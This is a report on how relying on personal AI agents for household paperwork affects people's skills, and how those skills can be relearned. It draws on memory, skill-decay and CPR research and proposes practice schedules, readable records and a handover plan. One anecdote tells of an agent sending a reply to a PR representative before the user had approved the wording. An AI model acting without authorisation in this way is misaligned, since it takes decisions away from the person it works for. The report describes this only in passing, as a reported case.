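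CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* includes the most favourable account, from Megan Roszak, a business founder and mother of twins in San Francisco. Her agent got her $250 back by returning online purchases, which she would not have bothered to do in the past. It also booked an appointment with her electric company, which she said saved her about 40 minutes.

Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, was impressed by an agent called Instinct but also uneasy about it. The agent collected insurance quotes, contacted airlines about missing points and summarised important email each morning. It also sent a reply to a company's PR representative while Bhatia was still working on the wording. Bhatia has since told it to always ask for permission, so Bhatia again decides what gets sent, but the agent still does the rest.

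In *My AI agent is making me lamer*, Desai (2026) reports an almost empty inbox and personal errands under control, but feels less interesting and feels "very weird" about relying on AI. Desai's spare time went to asking the agent about discounts instead of to art, reading and meeting people. Desai worries about this use of time, but doesn't mention getting worse at paperwork.

All three had been neglecting some of the work they gave to the agent. Roszak skipped returns, Bhatia wasn't getting to important emails, and Desai avoided doctors and budgeting. People like them have little practice to lose, and if they stopped using the agent, they might be no worse off than before they had it. A parent who ran a household's paperwork for a decade has more to lose, but may be less typical of the people who sign up first.

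### Surveys that people cite as proof of skill loss

Two studies from 2025 often appear in articles about AI and declining skills. In one, Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who gave more than 900 examples of using AI at work and reported how much critical thinking each involved. People who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically. Al-Sibai (2025) presented this as evidence of skill loss in *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills*.

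The survey measured how much effort people said they made while using AI. It didn't test how well they could think without it, before or after they started using it. People who make less effort with AI may still be able to do the work without it. They may also trust AI most with routine work that never needed much thought. The article quotes the researchers' warning that automation can leave people "atrophied and unprepared", but this repeats Bainbridge's argument from 1983, and the workers' answers couldn't establish it.

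In the other study, Gerlich correlated people's use of AI with their critical-thinking scores. A correlation can't show that anyone's score fell. People who find critical thinking difficult may use AI more often, and age or education could affect both AI use and scores.

Some people do say they feel their skills getting worse. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults who felt dependent on chatbots, one participant had noticed their coding skills "begin to atrophy" as they spent more time reviewing code than writing it. That may well be true, and neither survey measured such changes within the same person. But people don't reliably report their own experience with AI. When Mittal and colleagues asked participants to recall a time when an agent had failed them, only about half described a specific failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, yet 13 of the 16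 people who later read a description of it said they had experienced it. A gradual loss of skill could be at least as easy to miss.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have tested how well users of personal agents manage their own affairs after they stop using the agent. Trials that remove AI help use a similar method, but their participants solved fractions or learned to program, and had not spent months delegating their bill payments.

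The water customers in Lott's study come closest to this report's subject, because they had delegated a real household task and then resumed it. The billing records show how much water they used afterwards, but not whether they paid on time, understood the tariff or would have spotted an overcharge. Paying a water bill is also about the easiest task a household could take back.

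## How quickly lost skills and knowledge come back

Other fields offer more evidence on how people recover skills and knowledge, because psychologists have studied relearning since the 1880s, and armies and hospitals need people to be ready for tasks they rarely do. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on retaining skills, treats automated systems as another case of this problem.

### Three ways to measure recovery

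Suppose the parent who used to do the paperwork originally needed ten hours to learn to compare electricity tariffs, and ended up scoring 90 out of 100 on a test. After three years with the agent the parent scores 60, and three hours of practice bring the score back to 90. The drop in performance is 30 points, and the time to regain the former standard is three hours. Relearning savings, the measure that Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced in 1885, compares the two learning times:

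savings = (first learning time − relearning time) / first learning time

For the parent, savings are (10 − 3) / 10 = 0.7, or 70%. Savings of 0 mean relearning takes as long as learning did, and savings of 1 mean there is nothing to relearn.

A test on the first day can be misleading. The daughter might score 55 by guessing, nearly as high as her parent, and still need the full ten hours. Measuring savings shows that difference, but savings are only a proportion of the original learning time. If a skill took 1,000 hours to learn, savings of 70% still leave 300 hours of relearning.

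Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and relearned them later. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment with Dros as the only subject, and compared the results with those of Ebbinghaus and two people from an earlier German replication. The four people's savings, meaning the share of the original effort they were spared when relearning, ranged from 44% to 58% after 20 minutes and from 27% to 34% after a day. The loss then became much slower. After 31 days, Dros saved only 4%, but the other three still saved 20% to 26%. Nonsense syllables are a harsh test because they connect to nothing else a person knows.

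Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, explain what savings measure. Suppose that each minute of study adds the same amount, v, to the strength of a memory, so that L minutes produce a strength of vL. If a fraction f survives the gap, R minutes of relearning have to supply the rest:

vL = f·vL + vR

Dividing by vL gives (L − R) / L = f. Savings therefore equal the fraction that survived, however long the person first studied.

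This holds only if strength grows steadily with study time. It did for Ebbinghaus's syllables, but people learning a skill usually improve quickly at first and then more slowly. So the parent might become competent again in an hour but need much longer to regain the last few points. Taking back control requires only competence, so the household may struggle for less time than the parent needs to regain the former standard.

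### How far performance drops

Most research on disuse measures only the drop in performance. In 1998, Arthur and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 189 results from 53 articles in which people learned something, stopped using it and later took a test. In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel (2023) reprints most of these results and repeats the analysis for procedural skills. Tatel defines these as learned actions that involve movement, such as juggling or inserting a breathing tube. The table gives the average loss in standard deviations, with the number of results in brackets.

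| Time without use | All skills (Arthur and colleagues) | Movement skills, scored for accuracy (Tatel) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a week | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
| 8–14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15–28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29–90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91–180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181–365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
| More than a year | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

A loss of 1.27 standard deviations would take an average trainee to about the tenth percentile of the group as it was at the end of training. The 1998 paper's summary gives the loss after more than a year as 1.4. The figures don't rise steadily because the studies in each row tested different tasks. The last row, which matters most to the household, has the fewest results in one column and only seven in the other.

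Arthur and colleagues found that physical skills declined less than cognitive ones. The first-week results fit this. Movement skills had hardly faded, while the broader set, which included memorising nonsense syllables, had fallen by a full standard deviation. Speed also declined less than accuracy, by an average of 0.33 standard deviations compared with 1.02. The parent might fill in an insurance form almost as fast as before but make more mistakes.

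*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, covers training for work, which is closer to household administration. Decay was greatest in tasks with moderate mental demands and minimal physical ones, a description that also fits paperwork. According to Tatel, however, the meta-analysis included no gap longer than 180 days.

The largest meta-analysis is *Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025), with 1,344 results from 457 reports. It again covers only skills that involve movement. Accuracy fell by a further 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use, and speed by 0.06. People had lost half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months on tests of accuracy, 13 months on tests of speed, and 11 months on tests of both.

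Extending these rates to three years would be a mistake. A skill that lost half its gains in 6.5 months and kept falling at the same rate would soon be worse than before the training, which is hard to believe. Only 14 of the 493 gaps in Tatel's dissertation were longer than a year. Most of the studies were also of people who had recently finished a course, whereas the parent had ten years of practice. Real-world tasks faded more slowly than laboratory ones, and occasional practice during the gap seemed to help.

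Tatel adds that many retention tests give people a chance to relearn during the test. A golfer may miss the first putt by two feet and then land the next nine within six inches of the hole, and the average of all ten hides the bad start. First attempts may therefore be worse than the meta-analyses suggest, and recovery may be faster.

### Knowledge that lasts for decades

Harry Bahrick tested 733 people who had learned Spanish at school up to 50 years earlier. In *Semantic memory content in permastore* (1984), he reported that their knowledge declined for the first three to six years and then stayed level for up to 30 years before a final decline. People still remembered much of their Spanish after 50 years, although most had barely used it. Those who had taken more Spanish and earned better grades remembered more.

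The University of York's *Knowledge of foreign languages lasts a lifetime, new research shows* (2022) describes a similar study of almost 500 people who had taken French exams. Those who had taken their last exam 50 years earlier did as well as recent students, so the study doesn't show the early decline Bahrick found. However, people who volunteer for a French test decades after leaving school may be the ones who were good at French.

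The parent's general understanding of insurance probably lasts in the same way, since someone who has known for ten years what an excess is will hardly need to relearn it. But if Bahrick's curve applies, the parent is still in the period of decline after three years and could yet forget some of what seems secure. The rules and prices of household services also change, unlike Spanish grammar.

### How fast practice restores a skill

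The earliest studies of relearning, which Tatel summarises, followed only one or two people each. A psychologist named Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. Another researcher, Hill, tested his own typing after 25 years without practice and again after 50, when he was over 80. People in these studies couldn't match their old standard straight away, but they relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it.

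The US Army has studied gaps in practice about as long as the household's. Wisher concluded in *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve* that aptitude scores, active-duty status and a separation of up to 36 months could help predict who would regain critical skills quickly. But Tatel cites another military study in which simple refresher exercises often failed to restore soldiers' lost skills in tasks such as operating a tank's gunner position.

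The most detailed figures are for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions and rescue breaths given to someone whose heart has stopped. According to the American Heart Association's training guidelines, *Part 12* (2025), skills often decline within three months of a course. In one study that Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying.

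Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020), in *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, tested nursing students who all held a CPR certificate and found that few could perform CPR adequately. The researchers had randomly assigned them to four short practice sessions, spaced a day, a week, a month or three months apart. The table gives average scores at the start of each session, before that day's practice. The pass mark was 75.

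| Skill and spacing | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressions, daily | 62 | 81 | 86 | 90 |
| Compressions, every three months | 60 | 69 | 72 | 81 |
| Rescue breaths, daily | 18 | 70 | 86 | 88 |
| Rescue breaths, every three months | 23 | 44 | 61 | 68 |

With daily CPR practice, the average student could pass the compressions test after one session and the rescue breaths test after two. Students who waited three months between sessions needed three sessions to pass on compressions, and their average score for rescue breaths was still below the pass mark at the fourth. Nobody had recorded how well the students did when they first qualified, so some may have been learning the skill properly for the first time rather than relearning it.

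Daily practice has a drawback, though. When Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2022) followed the students further in *Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills*, compression scores fell over the next three to six months among those whose first sessions had been a day or a week apart, but not among those who had trained at longer intervals. The researchers suggest starting with sessions a few days apart and then spacing them out. For the parent, that could mean working through several old bills in the first week and a few more over the following months.

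Researchers disagree about how often people need to practise to stay competent. In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2018), Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned people to practise every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months, for up to three two-minute attempts each time. A year later, 58% of those who practised monthly could perform "Excellent CPR", compared with 26%, 21% and 15% of those who practised every 3, 6 and 12 months. The standard was strict, requiring at least 90% of compressions to be right in depth, speed and release. The monthly group also had the most practice in total, so the result may not be due to timing alone. In *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills* (2025), Silva, Couto and colleagues found no difference between practising every three months and every six, with both groups scoring about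 95%.

Practice at home is likely to work more slowly than CPR practice. CPR is a short, fixed routine that a manikin can score instantly, whereas a parent who chooses an insurance policy doesn't find out straight away whether it was a good one.

### Recovery in the household

The parent's old skills should return fairly quickly, but only with opportunities to practise. Suppose comparing insurance policies takes four attempts to relearn, and the household has three renewals a year. Relearning will take over a year if the parent waits for real renewals, but practising on old policies and online quotes could shorten that to a weekend.

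Research led by Arthur (2025) found that a little individual practice did much to maintain a team's performance, but a little team practice didn't do the same for individuals. If that applies to paperwork, each parent should do some of it alone, even if the couple would rather do it together.

Relearning savings can't help the daughter or the other parent with tasks they have never done, though a good teacher could. Practice also can't bring back what the couple never knew about their current arrangements. They have to find it in records, as the Finnish accountants did. This might take an evening or two if they have the agent's full history. Otherwise, they could search their email and bank statements, but they would need a full year of statements to find every annual payment, and some past decisions may have left no trace.

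Noticing problems depends on both skill and records. The parent needs to know roughly what a normal bill looks like, and will probably learn this within two or three months for monthly bills. Annual charges come only once a year, so learning what is normal takes longer unless the parent has old bills for comparison. The accountants took a year to discover that a step was missing from their work, so the ability to notice problems may be slow to return even when people are doing the task again.

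Little is known about whether people regain their willingness to do the work themselves. Liu and colleagues found that people gave up more readily just after losing an AI, but didn't test them again later. Cash and colleagues list AI's effect on people's disposition to think as an open question. Willingness could grow as the work becomes easier, and Tatel cites research in which military doctors were more confident about procedures they had done more often while deployed. But people who need practice don't always seek it. Tatel also notes that motorcyclists who return after a break are less likely than other riders to take training. In medicine, the American Heart Association reports that more frequent refresher sessions reduced attendance in one trial. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of CPR retraining for children's health workers, links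 frequent sessions to high dropout.

The next table applies this to a household that has delegated everything for three years. The recovery times are rough estimates because no study has measured them in agent users.

| Component | Best evidence | Likely time to recover | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill practised for years | Studies of typing, CPR and recalled soldiers | Days or weeks for frequent tasks; a year or more for annual ones without extra practice | Low to moderate |
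| General knowledge, such as how insurance works | Bahrick's study of school Spanish | Much of it never lost; some hours to catch up on changes | Moderate |
| Knowledge of current arrangements | The accountants' use of old records | Days with good records; up to a year without | Moderate |
| Noticing problems | Water customers and accountants | A few months for monthly bills; a year or more for annual ones | Low |
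| Skill never acquired | Classroom trials and studies of couples | As long as for any beginner, probably months | Moderate that it must be learned from scratch; low on the time |
| Willingness | No direct evidence on recovery | Unknown | Very low |

### When there is no time to relearn

Tatel compares riding a bicycle with giving CPR. An adult who gets back on a bicycle after many years may wobble at first but will soon ride smoothly, and the wobble rarely does harm. Someone who gives CPR after a long gap may improve just as quickly, but the patient's survival could depend on the first few compressions.

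Most household tasks leave room for mistakes while someone relearns them. If a parent pays the water bill late, the supplier sends a reminder and perhaps charges a fee. But a family stranded by a cancelled flight has to find another one that night, and a missed deadline for appealing a refused medical claim may be final. In such cases, the parent needs to do well on the first attempt, so being able to relearn quickly helps little.

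With advance notice, the couple can export the records and pay a few bills themselves while the agent can still catch mistakes. If the agent stops overnight, they have to find the accounts, relearn the work and deal with whatever is due that week, all at once. They are also likely to be least willing to take the work back then, because every task is at its hardest.

People may also stop using an agent because it made an expensive mistake. The parent's first task after three years would then be to contest a wrong charge or replace a cancelled policy rather than pay a water bill, and the agent might have made errors in the very records the parent needs.

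## Which abilities are worth keeping, and designs that keep them

A household can avoid much of that trouble by staying in practice while the agent still works. But practice takes time, and the couple got an agent to save time, so they have to decide which abilities are worth the effort. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how many are.

### Tools as part of the mind

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers asked where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins. Their best-known example is an imaginary man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what other people would remember. He always has his notebook at hand, can consult it easily, and trusts it without hesitation. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook serves as his memory and so counts as part of his mind. The philosopher Brie Gertler explains that, by the same reasoning, a calculator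 someone always carries and consistently uses may be part of how that person thinks.

On this view, testing the parent without the agent is like testing Otto without his notebook. He would do badly, but nobody would conclude that the notebook had harmed him. Clark still defends a version of this position in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), where he writes that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", and that recognising this should change how we think about the threats and promises of AI.

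An agent fits the description less well than a notebook. Otto reads his notes and acts on them himself, but the couple may never look at the insurance policy their agent bought, so it would be odd to say they know what it covers. Otto also owns his notebook, whereas a company can change an agent or shut it down.

A defender of the extended mind thesis can reply that brains are unreliable too. A stroke can destroy a person's memory overnight, but nobody tells people to rely less on their brains because of it. If the trouble with an agent is that it may disappear, the remedy could be to make it more dependable instead of having users practise without one. For example, users could be allowed to move everything to another agent.

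Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, go further and treat AI as part of the self. They accept that people have always given up some skills to their tools, but they see a danger in unstructured delegation, in which an AI takes over evaluating and judging while nobody decides what people should still do. They warn of a trap in which independent judgement becomes too hard to reclaim. The research on relearning suggests that this warning is too gloomy for skills people practised for years, though it is more plausible for people who never had the skills.

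### Skills that people may be glad to lose

Danaher (2018) uses his own finances as an example in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*. He found budgeting mind-numbingly boring and had failed at it several times. Then his bank began to sort his spending into categories and suggest savings. He no longer tries to track his spending in his head, and he has no doubt that his ability to do so is declining. But he now saves more and is more aware of what he spends.

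Danaher thinks it matters whether people value a task for its result or for its own sake. When people divide up a restaurant bill, they only need the right answer. The couple probably feel the same about the water bill, but they may value planning the family holiday for its own sake. If so, they have a reason to keep doing it even if the agent would do it better.

Danaher adds that people who are short of money or time have less attention for everything else. He cites research in which people on tight budgets did worse on tests of reasoning and self-control, and suggests that an assistant could relieve some of that load. This is only a prediction, but if it holds, an overloaded parent could be better off even after losing some skill.

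Some disabled people may gain even more, because they had little control over their paperwork to begin with. Someone with severe dyslexia may depend on a relative to open the post and decide what to do about it. If an agent reads the letters aloud and asks for a decision, that person makes more of the decisions than before. They now depend on a company instead of a relative, however, and would be in serious difficulty if the agent stopped. Arranging a backup is a better response to that risk than making them practise reading contracts.

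### What people need their skills for

The case against letting skills go doesn't depend on the agent stopping. People also use their skills to supervise it.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising an agent gradually weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Users have to approve more steps than they can examine, so they stop paying close attention. The accountants who pasted their software's answers into replies to the tax office are a good example. Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker, such as people's own reports that their attention has suffered.

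One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users evaluate a search engine's results, whereas with an agent they have to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. Another objection is that software can do the checking, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automatic checks for anything that needs no judgement. A second program could easily detect that a premium has risen by £90. But it couldn't take into account that the couple would rather pay the £90 than lose cover for their daughter, unless they had thought about it and told the program.

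Skills also help people direct their own lives. An agent that presents three insurance policies has already rejected all the others, possibly for its maker's benefit. Danaher takes this risk seriously but thinks critics exaggerate it. He argues that nobody's preferences are entirely their own, and that churches and governments shaped people's choices long before AI. People can also judge for themselves whether a choice made them happy, and stop using an assistant if it didn't.

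That last argument works better for films than for insurance, because a family can be happy with an overpriced policy for ten years. Danaher was also writing about assistants that mostly made suggestions and left the user to act on them. An agent that buys the policy removes one occasion for people to use the judgement he relies on.

A family that can't manage without its agent is also in a weak position when the price goes up. It can credibly threaten to switch to a competitor only if it can take its records with it.

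### When practice pays for itself

Danaher advises that people needn't worry about losing an ability if they value the task only for its result and are unlikely to lose the assistant, but should keep it up if they value doing the task or could well lose the assistant. He thought complete disconnection was rare enough that preparing for it might waste effort.

A calculation shows how rare it would have to be. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that practising takes the couple 6 hours a year, and that a sudden takeover would cost them 40 hours of work without practice and 10 hours with it. Practice then saves 30 hours, but only if a takeover happens. It pays when:

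yearly chance of a takeover × 30 hours > 6 hours

For practice to be worthwhile, the chance of losing the agent therefore has to exceed 6/30, or 20% a year. That is roughly an even chance of losing it within three years, so practice would not be worthwhile for a couple who expect their agent to last.

The answer changes if the couple might miss a deadline while they catch up. Suppose they value their time at £20 an hour. A £400 fine for missing a tax deadline is then equivalent to 20 hours, so if practice cuts the chance of missing it from 50% to 10%, it saves another 8 hours on average. If they missed the deadline to appeal a refused £6,000 medical claim, they would lose the equivalent of 300 hours. Cutting that risk from 25% to 5% would save another 60 hours on average.

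| Situation | Practice per year | Average saving in a takeover | Practice pays if the yearly chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No costly errors | 6 hours | 30 hours | 20% |
| Possible tax fine | 6 hours | 38 hours | 16% |
| Possible loss of a medical claim | 6 hours | 90 hours | 7% |
| No costly errors, but practice is slow and difficult | 20 hours | 30 hours | 67% |
| No costly errors, and good records already cut the takeover to 25 hours | 6 hours | 15 hours | 40% |

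The tax fine makes little difference, but the medical claim makes practice worthwhile even if the couple expect to lose the agent only once in about fifteen years. It makes sense to practise the few tasks where a mistake would be expensive and hard to undo, and to leave the rest to the agent. The fourth row could describe someone with a reading difficulty, for whom practice would rarely be worthwhile. In the last row, practice is worth less because the family already has good records. If keeping those records takes an hour a year and saves 15 hours in a takeover, it saves time on average whenever the yearly chance of losing the agent is above 7%.

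The table omits the value of practice while the agent is still running. If practice helps the couple catch one £100 overcharge a year, that offsets 5 of their 6 hours, and the threshold in the first row falls from 20% to about 3%. Practice also gives them some bargaining power. Taking over the work would require £800 worth of their time without practice and £200 worth with it, so the provider could charge the unpractised couple up to £600 more before they decided to leave. A competitor that could import their records would limit any price rise.

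### Help that teaches

Danaher describes the scientist David Krakauer's distinction between two kinds of tool. People who become skilled with an abacus can calculate without one because they have learned to picture it, whereas people who use a digital calculator are no better at arithmetic when they put it down. Krakauer thinks AI assistants are more like calculators. Designers have tested several ways of making them more like abacuses, though none of the tests described here involved people running a household.

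One way is to give a hint before the answer. Instead of switching the electricity supplier, the agent could point out that the bill has risen although the family used less power, and wait for the couple to work out why. In the Turkish school trial, a tutor that gave hints avoided the harm an ordinary chatbot caused, although it didn't raise exam scores. Cash and colleagues also cite preliminary evidence that people who use AI for feedback or for examples to imitate can later do better on their own.

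Even small hints can reduce learning, though. Danaher describes an experiment by van Nimwegen and colleagues in which people solved a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. Some had software that showed which moves the rules allowed. They were faster at first, but the people without hints later solved the puzzle more efficiently and remembered the solution better after eight months. Hints also take time and attention, so a couple would probably want them for only a few tasks a year.

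Another approach is to explain how the AI's choice differs from the one the user would probably have made. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 628 people who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. The researchers first trained a model to predict what most people would pick. If a character wanted to lose weight and people tended to choose Pilates, the explanation might say that running is better because it exercises the heart and lungs more. An ordinary explanation would list the advantages of running without mentioning Pilates.

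Everyone did five cases alone, then 14 cases with or without AI, then five more alone. The table gives scores on the last five, adjusted for how well people did on the first five.

| Help with the 14 cases | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| Reasons for the AI's choice only | 39% |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the user's own choice, made first | 43% |
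| Contrast with the choice most people would make | 47% |

People who saw the contrast with a likely choice scored 8 percentage points higher than those who saw ordinary reasons, a difference of less than half a question out of five. The comparison with the group without AI is less reliable, because Buçinca and colleagues removed people who scored below 20% during the 14 cases from the groups with AI but not from the group without it.

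Contrastive explanations didn't make people better at resisting bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. These explanations might teach the couple something about insurance without stopping them from approving the wrong policy that day.

The test also came right after the practice. Trattner recommends testing such designs after a delay and on new cases, and comparing them with both practice without AI and no extra practice. A design can help people more than no practice but less than doing the task themselves.

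Route guidance can teach in a third way, by naming landmarks. A driver who hears "turn left after the church" has a reason to look at the church, while "turn left in 200 yards" draws attention only to the distance. In a 2017 driving simulator study by Klaus Gramann and colleagues, drivers who heard more about the landmarks remembered them better than drivers who heard standard instructions.

The household version would be a more informative message. When the agent reports that it has paid the electricity bill, it could also name the supplier and the account, and explain that the bill is £6 higher because a fixed rate ended in October. The couple would learn something about their current arrangements without doing any work. But the messages would take longer to read, and people who ignore short messages are unlikely to read longer ones. Landmark guidance helps people remember a particular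 route, so the household equivalent would do little to maintain the skill of comparing suppliers.

### Work left for people to do

An agent could also deliberately leave some of the work to the person. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind suggest that a delegation system should "perhaps occasionally introduce minor inefficiencies" by giving people tasks it would otherwise give to an AI. They propose the idea for workplaces and report no test of it. The drawback is that the person will be slower than the agent and will sometimes get the task wrong.

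For junior employees, they propose that the system should track what each person can do, assign tasks slightly beyond that level, and withdraw help as the person improves. This would suit the daughter. At sixteen, she could book a dental appointment using a script the agent wrote. At seventeen, she could do it without the script, and by eighteen she could choose her own phone contract and ask the agent to criticise her choice.

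Tomašev and colleagues also want the system to handle routine matters smoothly and to slow people down when a decision is important or uncertain. This should reduce the risk that people approve everything out of habit because the agent asks too often. But it leaves people with the difficult cases and without the easy ones they could have learned from, a complaint Bainbridge made about industrial plants. The couple need some easy tasks as well, chosen because a mistake would do little harm.

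Scheduled practice is simpler, because the agent only has to leave the task to the person. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee AI regularly do the underlying task without it. Nobody has established how often a family would need to do this, although studies of resuscitation training favour short sessions spread over time. A household has an advantage over a lone learner because the agent can mark the work. A parent could choose a car insurance policy alone, then compare it with the agent's choice to see what they had missed.

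None of this teaches people to notice a problem without being told to look for one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest training and testing that ability at work by planting known errors in an agent's output. At home, the agent could put one invented charge in its monthly summary and reveal it a few days later if nobody has asked about it. This would give the couple a reason to read the summary, but they might also ring the supplier about the invented charge or start to wonder what else the agent had made up. This idea is also untested in households.

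### Records that a person can read

Good records preserve no skill, but they hold the knowledge that practice can't recover. Tomašev and colleagues propose a standard format in which an agent regularly saves the state of its work, so that another agent can resume a half-finished task. That would help a family to change providers. A family that wants to do the work itself needs something it can read without special software, in which each entry gives the reason for a decision as well as the decision. For the couple, part of it might look like this:

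| Item | Provider and payment | Next date | Normal amount | Rule the agent follows | Last decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car insurance | Policy in the first parent's name, paid yearly by card | Renews 14 March | £610 | Get three quotes a month before | Rejected a policy £40 cheaper because it excluded learner drivers |
| Electricity | Monthly direct debit from the joint account | Fixed rate ends 1 October | £80–£95 | Send a meter reading on the 1st | Changed supplier last year to save £120 |
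| Medical claim | Health insurer, reference number in the file | Appeal by 9 May | £1,400 | Ask before replying | Insurer refused the claim and the doctor is writing a letter |

The column for normal amounts would help the couple notice an overcharge. They would learn from the column for rules about jobs they didn't know existed, such as the meter reading. The Finnish accountants' use of old client files is the nearest thing to a test. It is encouraging, but nobody compared the accountants with those at a firm that had no such files.

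An agent could update such a record with almost no effort from the user. The family would still have to check now and then that it was complete and save a copy outside the agent. A list of every account a family owns would also be useful to a thief, so the family should keep passwords somewhere else.

### Objections to these designs

Users may switch the features off. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who had to choose before they saw the AI's advice felt less competent and less free than people who saw the contrast straight away, even though they learned about as much. How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned, and those who enjoyed the task more had learned very slightly less. If agent users are similar, they won't be able to tell which features are helping them and may drop the useful ones. They are more likely to keep features that need little effort,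 such as automatic records.

A second complaint is that the features are paternalistic. An adult who hates paperwork is entitled to forget how to do it, and an agent that withholds an answer for the user's own good treats a customer like a pupil. This is a strong objection to compulsory practice but a weak one to records, which take no choice away from anyone. An agent could ask at the start which abilities the user wants to keep, and not try to preserve the others. The choice is harder when several people share an agent. If the first parent turns off all practice, the daughter loses her chance to learn and the second parent loses a backup, though neither made the decision.

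In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that AI companies have no apparent economic incentive to reduce people's dependence on their products, especially if that means encouraging people to use them less. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found only ten on threats to cognition or mental health, and none on the loss of skills. A keyword search can miss papers that use other terms, but ten is far fewer than the thousands on AI safety in general.

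Dependence could also grow without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that if developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users who approve everything will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries would make users even less likely to check carefully.

Chalkidis and Søgaard call for public information campaigns and regulation. A rule requiring agents to export readable records would be far easier to write and enforce than one requiring them to keep their users competent. It would also have some commercial support, since any company trying to win customers from a competitor would want those customers to be able to bring their records.

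### A handover for the household

The couple should start preparing while the agent is working well. The preparations can fit into about the six hours a year that the calculation assumed. Each month, the parents take turns paying one bill themselves, which takes about two hours a year. Once a year, one parent spends two hours on an insurance renewal before looking at the agent's recommendation, and the other parent does the same with a different policy the next year. They spend another hour reading and correcting the exported record together. In the remaining hour, the daughter makes a booking or a purchase on her own.

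The second parent and the daughter have more to learn than the first parent, so they should get the larger share of the new tasks. The first parent can watch and answer questions but shouldn't take over when the other two are slow. If the family has a medical claim or a tax return in progress, both parents should know the deadline, even if they leave the rest to the agent.

Suppose the company then announces that the agent will stop in eight weeks. In the first week, the couple export everything, save a copy on their own computer and put every date for the next twelve months in a calendar. They also check where each company they deal with sends its letters and warnings, because some may go to an address that only the agent reads.

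For the next three weeks, they do whatever falls due themselves and have the agent check it afterwards. For the last four weeks, they take away its permission to pay or send anything, so it can only point out what they missed. On the final day, they cancel its access to their bank and email accounts. They should keep comparing their bank statements with the record for a full year, to catch any annual payment the agent left out.

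If the agent stops overnight, the couple should spend the first evening looking only for things due in the next two weeks that they couldn't put right later, such as an appeal, a tax return or a policy about to lapse. They can pay the water bill late if they have to. Over the following weekend, they should go through the last saved record and twelve months of bank statements, and divide the regular jobs between them.

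They may well sign up for another agent after that. With the record, they won't have to explain their arrangements from memory, and after doing the work for a few weeks, they will know which jobs they want to keep. When the daughter moves out, she can take a blank copy and fill in her own rent and phone contract.
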